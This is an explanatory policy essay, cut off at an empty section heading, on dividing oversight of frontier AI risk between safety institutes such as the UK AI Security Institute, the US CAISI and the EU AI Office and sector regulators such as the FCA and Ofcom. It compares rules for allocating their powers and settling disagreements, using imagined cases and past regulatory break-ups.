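# Dividing oversight of AI risk among several regulators and settling their disagreements

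## The bodies that oversee AI risk and what each can order

Several public bodies can oversee the same artificial intelligence (AI) system. Since 2023, some governments have run technical institutes that test the most capable general-purpose models for severe dangers, such as help with cyber attacks. Regulators of finance, medicine, communications and data protection, most of them older than these institutes, oversee how firms in their fields use AI. These bodies can reach conflicting judgments, and it must then be clear whose decision counts. Anyone designing or judging this division of work first needs to know what each body can do today.

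Suppose a group of banks wants to use an AI model to find flaws in their own code and repair them before criminals discover them. The banks' regulator favours access because every unrepaired flaw puts customers' money at risk. A government institute that tests AI models opposes it because thieves could use the model to find the same flaws, and they are more likely to get hold of it as more people have access. Both bodies accept the same test results but disagree about which danger is larger.

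The quarrel is fictional, but its elements are real. In April 2026 the British business secretary, Liz Kendall, told company leaders that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos, a new model from the American developer Anthropic, and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that finding together with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a scheme to give some of the world's largest technology companies a head start on the flaws that Mythos can find. The same capability was a reason both for caution and for giving those companies early access.

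### Terms for who decides

The model in the dispute is a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The institute is a *safety body*, a public body whose task is to find and prevent severe harm from AI models, whether or not it has legal powers. The banks answer to a *sector regulator*, which oversees one field, such as finance, medicine or communications, including the use of AI there. Much of a sector regulator's work is *conduct regulation*, which covers how firms treat customers, patients or users rather than large-scale danger. In finance, some countries split these jobs between one body for stability and another for conduct, an arrangement lawyers call *twin peaks*.

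The safety institute's influence can depend on a few words in a statute. If the law lets it *advise*, it may send the financial regulator its test results, but the regulator may ignore them. A right to *be consulted* is slightly stronger, because the regulator must ask for the institute's view and consider it. The regulator is still the *lead regulator*, meaning it makes the decision after hearing from the other bodies. Under either arrangement, the institute cannot stop the banks from getting the model.

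Under a rule of *joint consent*, a system may go ahead only if every named body agrees, so the institute can block the model either by refusing or by not responding. Under a *veto*, the regulator's approval usually takes effect unless the institute blocks it by a deadline, so the banks get the model if the institute misses that deadline. Much of the practical difference lies in the *default outcome*, which is what happens if the bodies reach no decision in time. A legislature can set the default either way, whatever it calls the power, so the default is the first thing to look for in a draft clause.

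A *veto over release* is one body's power to stop the release of an AI system that another body would allow. The institute would like to have this power here. A *veto over enforcement* is one body's power to stop another regulator from acting against a firm or system. Suppose the banks already have the model, it brings down a payment system during a scan, and the financial regulator wants to order one bank to switch it off. A body that could forbid that order would hold a veto over enforcement, and using it would keep the model running. A minister, board or court may hold an *override*, the power to set a veto aside.

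Whoever decides can make a *false approval*, which lets a dangerous system through, or a *false refusal*, which stops a safe one. In the banks' case, a false refusal can also harm people, because criminals may exploit flaws that the banks could have repaired.

Designers then need to list, for a real country, what each body oversees, what it can order and whom it must consult first. A body may oversee models, products or uses. A *model* is the trained system itself, and one model may underlie thousands of products. A *product* is something that a company builds on the model and sells, such as a chatbot or a code scanner. A *use* is what a particular bank or hospital does with the product. As a rough test, a body can order something if a firm that refuses faces a legal penalty, regardless of how expert the body is or whether it takes part in discussions.

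### United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the main federal office for testing frontier models. It manages voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluates foreign models and, in theory, coordinates federal agencies on AI risk, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. No statute gives it these tasks. Its role is advisory, because nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its findings.

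CAISI does this with little money. Transformer puts its funding for the year at about $15 million: a $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives about $10 million a year, and the loan probably explains the difference. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Either ratio gives the British institute roughly $80 million to $90 million. The Associated Press also calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This new name fits a presidential order of 29 September that tells the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*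 (2026).

CAISI has no statutory basis, so it has little protection when its superiors change their minds. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, though testing continued, according to two unnamed sources cited by Transformer.

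Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for early government access to new AI models but gives the government no power to block them. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at the American firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, explains how the order works. Federal agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process, with a threshold above which a system counts as a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for models that cross it. Under the framework, government testers could have access to a model during a 30-day window before release. An earlier version of the order set the window at 90 days, but the White House shortened it to address industry's concerns.

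The order does not require developers to get clearance, and they can legally stay out of the framework. The scheme is therefore weaker than even a right to be consulted, because a developer can decline to show its model at all. The Cravath lawyers warn that today's voluntary standards may become binding later. They also see an accountability problem in the classified threshold, since developers may know little about what determines whether the framework covers them.

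President Trump's order also gives the defenders' side of the banks' dispute to a different department, the Treasury, which is to create an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Treasury therefore has reason to want many defenders to have capable models, while the testers at Commerce have reason to ask who else will get them. Slaughter and May mentions no rule in the order for settling a disagreement between the two departments.

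The Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced on 4 October, is responsible for coordination. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. CAISI is not represented among them. The leaders have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to hear from companies, consumers, religious organisations and others and to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring describes the Force as coordinating and reporting, and mentions no power to order developers to act or to settle disputes between agencies.

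Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The accord is voluntary and gives no public body any new power. The audit reports go to each company's own board.

Other federal agencies hold the binding powers. The Commerce Department can use export controls to cut off foreign access to a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission are investigating alleged harms from AI. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether many medical devices containing AI can be sold. The last three regulate products and the behaviour of firms, and none of them has to follow CAISI's view of the underlying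 model. Several states now require transparency plans and incident reports from developers, and Illinois requires safety audits, though bills pending in Congress could change the balance between state and federal law.

### United Kingdom

AISI has much more money and standing than CAISI but no more legal power. Its influence comes from being useful to developers and ministers. The government established it in 2023, and a recent Budget set aside £120 million for it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Transformer reports that AISI feeds its findings into regulatory regimes and works alongside the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber defence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list multiple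 vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

AISI also needs developers' permission to test their models. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about the dangers of AI at the end of November, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He did not announce a duty to accept that help. A foreign government can also block access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked access for testers outside the United States, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. If British law had required AISI's consent for release while access was blocked, AISI would have had to decide without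 seeing the models.

Even AISI's place in government is unsettled. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, and on the page that carries it AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, that department no longer exists and its cyber security bill has passed to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A drafter needs to know which minister answers for a safety body, because that minister may also have the power to override it.

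British ministers chose to regulate AI at the point of use, through existing regulators. In January 2026 the science department asked 19 of them to publish plans for handling AI within their existing mandates; the number comes from *Passing The Buck*, a commentary blog post by AI Central. The King's Speech in May, which sets out the laws the government plans to pass, announced 37 bills, none of them on AI. Some members of the House of Lords want one authority instead. Lord Holmes proposed a single AI regulator, and Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience that would cover more than the 12 infrastructure sectors in the cyber bill. Mondaq reports that the government rejects the single-regulator model.

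The chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that the FCA, which polices how financial firms behave, was not yet asking for new powers over AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) lists the laws he means to use to the full: the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the legislation on money laundering, and two statutes on competition and consumers, the Enterprise Act 2002 and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Rathi did identify a gap in the rules, which is that financial regulation does not cover tools that give general information about money without a recommendation for the individual. He thought the boundary might eventually have to move, and called that a question for society and Parliament.

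Within those limits, the FCA expects senior managers at banks to answer personally for AI systems, and it has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. It works with the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles data protection, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. On 30 October the four published a joint statement on AI agents, programs that buy things or deal with businesses on a user's behalf. They said that an organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for it under existing law, but they mostly did not address the responsibilities of the model's maker.

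Overseeing AI by how it is used has a weak point: the FCA can order a bank to check its AI, but the bank's check may consist largely of the developer's assurances. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material to their business. For those highly material outside systems, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. The detailed answers come from 105 firms that chose to take part, so the percentages describe only those firms.

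Parliament has given financial regulators one way to oversee a bank's supplier directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, which the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the Bank's arm for the soundness of banks and insurers) and the FCA then oversee jointly. A different week's edition of Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports five new designations and says that oversight covers only specific services to the financial sector. If the Treasury designated an AI developer, the three regulators could examine the service it sells to banks, but not what it releases to everyone else.

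When people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent, Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the scandal because of the way the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports that the government promised to close the loophole, and that by April 2026 ministers were seeking powers to rewrite large parts of the Act. An inventory that sorted powers by subject and assigned online harm to Ofcom would have got this case wrong, because Ofcom's powers depend on the wording of the Act, which Parliament wrote with other services in mind.

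#### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The largest prospective change in Britain is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates rules that since 2018 have required the country's most critical services to defend their computer systems. It would let regulators designate critical suppliers to those services and impose cyber requirements on them. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. It is meant to establish how AI-related cyber incidents occur and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and industry consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

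Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could be covered as a critical supplier once an energy company or data centre uses its model. Miller, writing in *Cyber security* after the Commons debate on the bill, describes a narrower power for the government to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Any reporting of near misses by firms would be voluntary. The MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of a case the clause would cover, but the minister had none ready and said he might need to reply by letter.

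Both pieces are opinion, and Miller is an executive at a security vendor. They may be compatible if the inspection powers begin only after an incident. A designer should check the final text for that trigger, because powers that begin after an incident could not be used in time to decide whether the banks should have had the model. The trigger also matters to an objection from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Before the government tabled the clause, she objected that its plans put no obligation on developers and might require only the operators of essential services to report incidents, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Smith's reading would partly answer her objection, while Miller's would leave most of it unanswered.

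Neither commentator describes a power to stop a release. In September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. But they rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere, as reported in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. That is also a reason to doubt a national veto over releases, at least for a country that gets most of its frontier models from abroad.

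The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were to examine the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Under the bill's general reporting rules, an organisation would notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would also receive the notices. Business Quarter does not list AISI among the recipients, although AISI is best placed to say whether the fault lay in the model. Lord Tarassenko has sought amendments on statutory powers for AISI, which would be the natural place to settle whether it receives the notices.

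If two British bodies disagreed about a model today, the dispute would probably go to ministers. Burnham has announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its safety. Such a committee can put pressure on everyone involved, but creating it does not give AISI or the FCA any new power over a developer.

### European Union

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body power over AI models. Its AI Act puts general-purpose models under the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, backed by penalties, according to AI Central. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers, must continuously assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious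 incidents promptly. The relevant article of the Act imposes continuing duties, which the AI Office enforces through its orders, and TechRadar points out that the article contains no single shutdown mechanism.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is effectively an order, because a provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has the position of a lead regulator for models. Before it evaluates a model itself, it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, but the board's opinion does not bind it.

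National authorities supervise most other AI systems. In the 2024 text, each member state names at least one market surveillance authority, which can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system. For banks' high-risk systems, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. But when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises both. The Commission proposed widening the AI Office's share of supervision in November 2025, and the legislature amended the Act in 2026, so the current consolidated text is the one to rely on for this division. The Act also has a procedure for disputes between national authorities.

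### The inventory

| Body | What it oversees | What it can order | Whom it must consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| CAISI | Models, where the developer agrees | Nothing | No one by statute; its tasks have no statutory basis |
| Agencies running the framework of Executive Order 14409 | "Covered frontier models" before release | Nothing; developers may decline the 30-day window | The order sets up a joint process between agencies |
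| Commerce Department, through export controls | Foreign access to models | An end to that access | Need not heed CAISI |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal policy on AI | No power over developers reported | Companies, consumers, religious and public interest groups, for its report |
| Federal Trade Commission, Securities and Exchange Commission, Food and Drug Administration | Products and the conduct of firms | Remedies under each agency's existing law | Need not heed CAISI |
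| **United Kingdom** | | | |
| AISI | Models, where the developer agrees | Nothing | No one by statute |
| FCA | Use of AI by financial firms | Compliance with financial, consumer and competition law | The Prudential Regulation Authority, before making rules |
| Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority and FCA together | Designated suppliers' services to finance | Compliance with the regime for critical third parties | One another; the Treasury chooses the suppliers |
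| Ofcom | Online services within the Online Safety Act | Compliance with that Act, which left a gap over Grok | Works with the FCA and others through a joint forum |
| Government, under the AI clause (not yet law) | Incidents with AI agents; on Smith's reading, developers' models too | Information; on Smith's reading, inspections and tests | Industry, on the secondary legislation |
| **European Union** | | | |
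| AI Office | General-purpose models | Information, access, restriction and recall | The AI Board, before evaluating a model (2024 text) |
| National authorities | Most other AI systems | Correction, withdrawal and recall (2024 text) | Other authorities, in cross-border cases |

CAISI and AISI, the two bodies dedicated to understanding dangerous models, cannot issue orders. Sector regulators can issue many kinds of orders, but to banks, broadcasters or device makers, and seldom to the developer of the model. Only the AI Office combines general oversight of models with the power to restrict them. The Commerce Department can also act against a model, using powers designed to control exports.

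In the banks' dispute, a British developer could sell its model over AISI's objection, and the FCA could then supervise how each bank used it. An American developer could also sell its model to the American banks, since an export control only keeps a model from foreigners. In the EU, the AI Office could restrict the model even if every financial supervisor wanted the banks to have it. If the FCA favours access, it can leave the banks free to use the model, but its financial rules give it no obvious way to make a developer supply one.

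## Drawing the line between a safety body and sector regulators

If a legislature gave AISI or CAISI the power to issue orders, some of those orders would concern systems that a sector regulator already oversees. The statute would need a rule for deciding which body is responsible. Lawmakers can divide the work by the objective each body pursues, by the layer of technology, by sector, or by how severe the harm could be. The differences between these rules show up when someone applies them to particular systems, so it helps to try all four on the same three imaginary ones:

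- The *medical assistant* answers hospital doctors' questions about diagnosis and drugs. A company built it on a frontier model that also knows enough biology to help someone make a virus more dangerous.
- The *trading agents* buy and sell shares for forty investment firms. All forty firms use the same underlying model, so a sudden fall in prices could make every agent sell at once. Each agent works well when someone tests it alone.
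- The *chatbot* answers questions about anything, and millions of people ask it about their pensions and debts. Its developer does not market it as a financial adviser, and no bank stands between it and the user.

### By objective

Under this rule, each body pursues one public aim wherever it arises: severe harm for the safety body, fair treatment for conduct regulators.

The idea comes from the twin peaks system in finance, which Michael Taylor proposed in his 1995 paper *Twin Peaks: A Regulatory Structure for the New Century*. At the time, Britain regulated banking, securities and insurance separately. In *Redrawing the regulatory map*, Taylor (1997) argued that a decade of market changes had made those divisions outdated. He wanted to replace them with two commissions, one for financial stability and one for consumer protection.

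The Independent's *Regulators back Taylor's twin-peaks theory* reports that two senior regulators at the time were sympathetic. One of them accepted that the reform would split up the Securities and Futures Authority. Imro, which regulated investment managers, was more cautious, and one of its directors said the plan was not the only option. Britain instead chose a single regulator for all of finance, according to Fin24's *Twin Peaks is not for SA* (2014). It moved to twin peaks only after the 2008 financial crisis, when Parliament divided the work between the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA and gave the PRA a limited veto over the FCA. In 2008 the US Treasury drew up a version, described in CNNMoney's *Read the proposal* (2008), with three objectives: market stability, the soundness of firms that benefit from government guarantees, and business conduct. Congress did not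 adopt it.

A body with one aim is easier to staff and to judge. The safety body would hire biologists and security researchers, the conduct regulator would hire people who know how firms sell things, and Parliament could ask each whether it had achieved its aim. The division also works when the market changes, since a new kind of product does not need a new regulator.

Giving each regulator its own aim does not determine whose order counts when their orders conflict, as they could over the medical assistant. A doctor with an unusual case might ask it how a virus passes from one patient to another, and the answer would also help someone who wanted to spread the virus. The safety body tells the developer to make the assistant refuse such questions, while the medical regulator tells the developer to make it answer, because a patient could die if it refuses. Each body is pursuing its own objective,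 but both orders concern the same setting in the same software.

The trading agents cause a different overlap, because finance already has a central bank to deal with large-scale danger. A market crash that starts with AI agents is both a threat to financial stability and a severe harm from an AI model, so the central bank and the safety body could both claim the case. The chatbot is easier to assign because bad pension advice is a conduct problem. A conduct regulator would handle it if its rules covered general information about money, but the FCA's rules do not.

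### By layer

A legislature can instead have the safety body oversee models and sector regulators oversee products and uses. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes much of the case for regulating a model's developer as well as its users. The developer knows the most about what the model can do. It can also change the training data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which a hospital that buys the finished product cannot do. And because many businesses may come to depend on the same few models, one flaw could spread through the economy, much as the failure of a very large bank could.

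Ritchie and colleagues reject the objection that the law should regulate only the uses of a technology, because other industries have rules for both the technology and its uses. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, a doctor must still prescribe it properly, and the patient may not resell it. The medical assistant fits this pattern. The safety body tests the underlying model for dangerous biological capabilities, and the medical regulator decides whether the product is good enough for hospitals.

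Neither regulator catches the danger from the trading agents, which comes from forty firms using the same model at the same moment. The safety body tests the model and finds nothing wrong with it, and the financial regulator visits each firm and finds adequate controls. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) points out that safety is not a property of a model in isolation, since many risks depend on the surrounding system, its users and their purposes. A drafter could close this gap by making the financial stability authority responsible for failures across firms and letting it require the developer to list a model's financial customers.

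A chatbot that gives pension advice is hard to assign to a regulator when one company makes both the model and the product and the public uses it directly. Financial regulators supervise financial firms, and no such firm is involved. The EU avoids this gap by having the AI Office oversee both the model and the product in such cases, but that could leave questions about pension advice to officials whose expertise is in models.

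### By sector alone

The simplest rule is for each regulator to cover all AI in its own field, with no new enforcer. The safety body, if there is one, only gives advice. This is the British policy of regulating at the point of use, which dates from 2018.

There are good reasons for the policy. A medical regulator knows what a dangerous dose looks like, and a financial regulator knows how firms mislead customers. Sector regulators can adapt their rules to the setting where a system operates, and firms deal with an authority they already know. The Tony Blair Institute endorses the approach for these reasons but warns that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical staff to carry it out. By September 2024, the government had allocated £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade.

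According to Ritchie and colleagues, ministers acknowledged as early as 2021, in the National AI Strategy, that sectors might also take contradictory approaches and that overlapping mandates might burden firms. Some fields have no regulator. The Tony Blair Institute gives educational technology as an example, and cites misinformation as a problem that affects many sectors.

No regulator is responsible for the most serious danger from the medical assistant, which is that a stranger could use it to modify a virus. The medical regulator assesses whether the product is safe and effective for patients, but a modified virus could also harm people who are not patients. To cover them, the regulator would need a wider remit and expertise in biological weapons. The regulators of finance, education and agriculture would each need the same expertise for products built on the same model.

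Taylor's complaint about dividing regulation into banking, securities and insurance applies here too. Those categories stopped working when firms and products crossed them, and a general-purpose model crosses nearly every sector boundary as soon as it is released. The chatbot is a financial service when someone asks about a mortgage and a medical one when the same person asks about a rash, so several regulators could each claim part of it. The trading agents, by contrast, clearly belong to the financial regulators, although those regulators may know little about the model the agents share.

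### By severity of harm

Under the last rule, the safety body takes any case where the possible harm exceeds a threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, and sector regulators take the rest. The appeal is that the people with the rarest expertise work on the largest dangers, whatever the layer or sector, and leave ordinary complaints to others.

Someone must estimate the harm before anyone knows who is responsible for estimating it. The medical assistant seems clearly to belong to the safety body, because an engineered virus could kill very many people. The chatbot is harder to assign. If its bad advice costs five million people £200 each, no individual suffers a severe loss, but together they lose £1 billion. Whether the safety body is responsible then depends on whether the statute counts harm per person or in total. The trading agents raise the same problem, since each firm's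 agent may fall below the threshold while all forty together exceed it.

A drafter can avoid some of this by using a stand-in for severity that can be measured in advance. Ritchie and colleagues suggest starting with the amount of computation used to train a model, and give the example of a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any model released at the time had used. They expect the threshold to need adjusting and supplementing, for instance with the number of users or signs of dangerous capabilities, partly because newer models also improve by doing more computation when they answer. Training computation doesn't indicate how harmful the chatbot's pension advice is, though, and the threshold only determines which models are scrutinized, not who handles each harm.

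| Dividing line | Medical assistant | Trading agents | Chatbot giving financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Safety body for biology, medical regulator for patients; overlap over what the assistant should refuse | Safety body and central bank both have a claim; overlap | Financial conduct regulator; gap if its statute omits general information |
| **Layer** | Safety body for the model, medical regulator for the product; little overlap | Safety body for the model, financial regulator for each firm; gap over all firms together | Safety body for the model; gap over the advice if no financial firm is involved |
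| **Sector alone** | Medical regulator; gap over biological misuse | Financial regulators; no formal gap, but little knowledge of the model | Several regulators, depending on the question; overlap, and gaps in fields with no regulator |
| **Severity** | Safety body for biology, medical regulator for ordinary errors; overlap if errors are widespread | Depends on whether the statute counts one agent or all forty | Financial regulator, unless small losses add up to a severe one |

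Dividing by layer is the best starting point of the four, because a drafter can usually tell a model from a product before anything has gone wrong, and the body that examines the model can deal with the company that can change it. It also needs a threshold for which models it covers, a named body for failures that spread across firms, and a rule for companies that sell their models directly to the public. No dividing line removes a conflict between two legitimate aims, so the medical assistant's refusals would remain a problem even with these additions. The safety body could still require a change to the model that makes the product worse for patients.

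### Whether conflicting goals need separate agencies

One could avoid the boundary altogether by giving every aim to a single AI regulator. The argument against doing so has three steps:

1. Preventing severe danger sometimes conflicts with other goals, such as wider access to useful systems.
2. An agency with conflicting goals tends to neglect the one that is harder to measure.
3. So each goal should have its own agency.

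The goals do conflict in some cases, such as the banks' dispute, but in others they support each other. A conduct regulator can make a developer correct false advice while a safety body makes it guard the model against theft, and neither gets in the other's way. The strength of the case for separation therefore depends on how often the goals conflict.

Having several regulators did not help much in an older financial case, Britain's scandal over badly sold personal pensions, because each had the same conflicting goals. Four regulators took part in the investigation, according to Accountancy Age. They had duties to both financial firms and consumers, and consumer groups believed that concern for the firms' future had prevailed. The four also quarrelled over how to run the investigation and what punishment to impose.

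For the second step, the main source is Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, observes that every American federal agency has several goals. His central claim, as quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), is that agencies "systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure" when those goals conflict with more measurable ones. This happens because an agency gets little credit for succeeding at something if nobody can tell whether it has succeeded, so its managers put their effort elsewhere.

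Applied to AI, this predicts that a single regulator would neglect severe danger, because it could count the complaints it resolved and the products it approved but not the attacks it prevented by restricting a model. The prediction is plausible, but it depends on both of Biber's conditions. A dangerous capability would meet neither if testers could measure it reliably and developers could remove it without making the model less useful.

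#### Two American break-ups

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The reform followed the three-step argument closely, but its effect is harder to judge. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down under the new regulator's supervision, and the presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator's practices.

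The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, fits Biber's mechanism even better. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. Revenue is much easier to measure than the blowouts that careful inspection prevents. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in April 2010, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the service split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. All three stayed within his department, so a secretary who wanted more drilling could still put pressure on the safety bureau.

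In these cases, American officials twice accepted the argument after seeing what mixed goals could do. The cases do not show how many accidents separation prevented, because nobody can observe the same industry under the old agency. They are also imperfect comparisons for the AI boundary, because both agencies combined safety with promoting an industry or earning income from it. A safety body and a financial conduct regulator both restrain firms, so their goals conflict less often. The history therefore supports keeping AI safety away from officials whose job is to promote AI more strongly than it supports keeping it away from the FCA.

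The argument is also missing a premise between its second and third steps. Moving a hard-to-measure goal to a separate agency protects it from competition with the original agency's other goals, but the new agency must still compete for money in the budget. Legislators may find its success just as hard to see as the original agency's managers did. CAISI, for example, has one main job and very little money.

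#### Does a split only move the conflict?

Critics of separation can reply that assigning conflicting goals to two agencies does not remove the conflict. If the medical regulator wants the assistant to answer and the safety body wants it to refuse, each can act on its own view, and the developer may receive incompatible orders. Wall and Eisenbeis (1999) studied the same choice in financial regulation in *Financial Regulatory Structure and the Resolution of Conflicting Goals*, and wrote that a single agency with two conflicting goals is likely to resolve the conflict consistently.

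The reply is correct, but it leaves out who can see the conflict. Inside one agency, a manager can settle the matter in a meeting, and outsiders learn only the result. If the manager always favours the measurable goal, nobody may notice for years. A dispute between two agencies produces letters, published advice and perhaps an appeal to a minister, so Parliament can see what the country gave up and hold someone responsible for the choice. This open process takes longer, so a developer or hospital has to wait for the answer.

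Splitting oversight is justified despite that drawback when a single regulator would repeatedly sacrifice one goal to another without saying so, and when the law provides a way to settle disputes between the agencies. Without one, the stronger or faster agency may prevail. Requiring a single regulator by law to publish its reasons for trading one goal against another would bring some of the same benefit, although its own staff would still write those reasons.

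### Who should enforce the rules in Britain

In January 2025 the British government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also planned to keep supporting sector regulators. Had it followed through, Britain would have moved from dividing work by sector towards dividing it by layer. People still disagree about who should enforce such rules.

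The most direct proposal, from a policy brief by the campaign group ControlAI, is to turn AISI into an independent regulator under the science department, with the power to license frontier developers and enforce safety standards. The experts who find a danger could then act on it themselves, without first persuading a second body that might understand it less well.

The Tony Blair Institute opposes this. It wants AISI to have its own statute and freedom from day-to-day political control, but no enforcement powers, because becoming a regulator would damage its position as a trusted technical body. A developer that expects a penalty for every fault has a reason to show testers less. The institute compares this arrangement to the National Data Guardian, an official with statutory independence who gives guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement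 powers. It also wants AISI to be able to share findings with sector regulators, which could then use AISI's tools and access to models instead of each building their own.

A safety body can therefore have secure legal status without being a regulator, a distinction that calls to "put AISI on a statutory footing" can obscure. The institute considers secure status important in itself. It cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was due to become independent of government but never did, and which the institute believes lost effectiveness as a result.

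Ritchie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AISI but are more open to creating a new regulator for frontier developers. The regulator would require developers to keep risks within tolerable limits, protect models from theft and give information to regulators, customers and users. The law would state these principles and leave companies some choice about how to meet them. AISI would stay separate and supply expertise, as the National Cyber Security Centre does for cyber defence. The GovAI researchers also worried that the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach, which would strengthen the case against making AISI the enforcer.

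The paper takes two objections to its plan seriously. Britain is a small market, and developers might withdraw their models rather than meet requirements that apply nowhere else. Strict rules could also deny British users the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce danger worldwide. The paper proposes building on what companies have already promised and aligning with the EU. This lowers the cost of complying but also limits what a British regulator could demand.

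The case for keeping testing and enforcement apart depends heavily on AISI needing developers' permission to examine their models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and also sets safety standards. It can test a car without the manufacturer's consent. If Parliament gave AISI a legal right to examine models, AISI would lose less by becoming a regulator, but it would still lose something, because developers volunteer explanations and early warnings that no access power can easily compel.

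The Tony Blair Institute was less certain in 2024 that Britain needed a new frontier regulator soon. It said one might eventually be necessary and that opinion differed on the timing. It also judged that the AI systems of the time posed limited cyber risks. AISI's April 2026 finding on Mythos's offensive cyber ability has made that judgement, and much of the argument for waiting, out of date.

#### The 2026 committee reports

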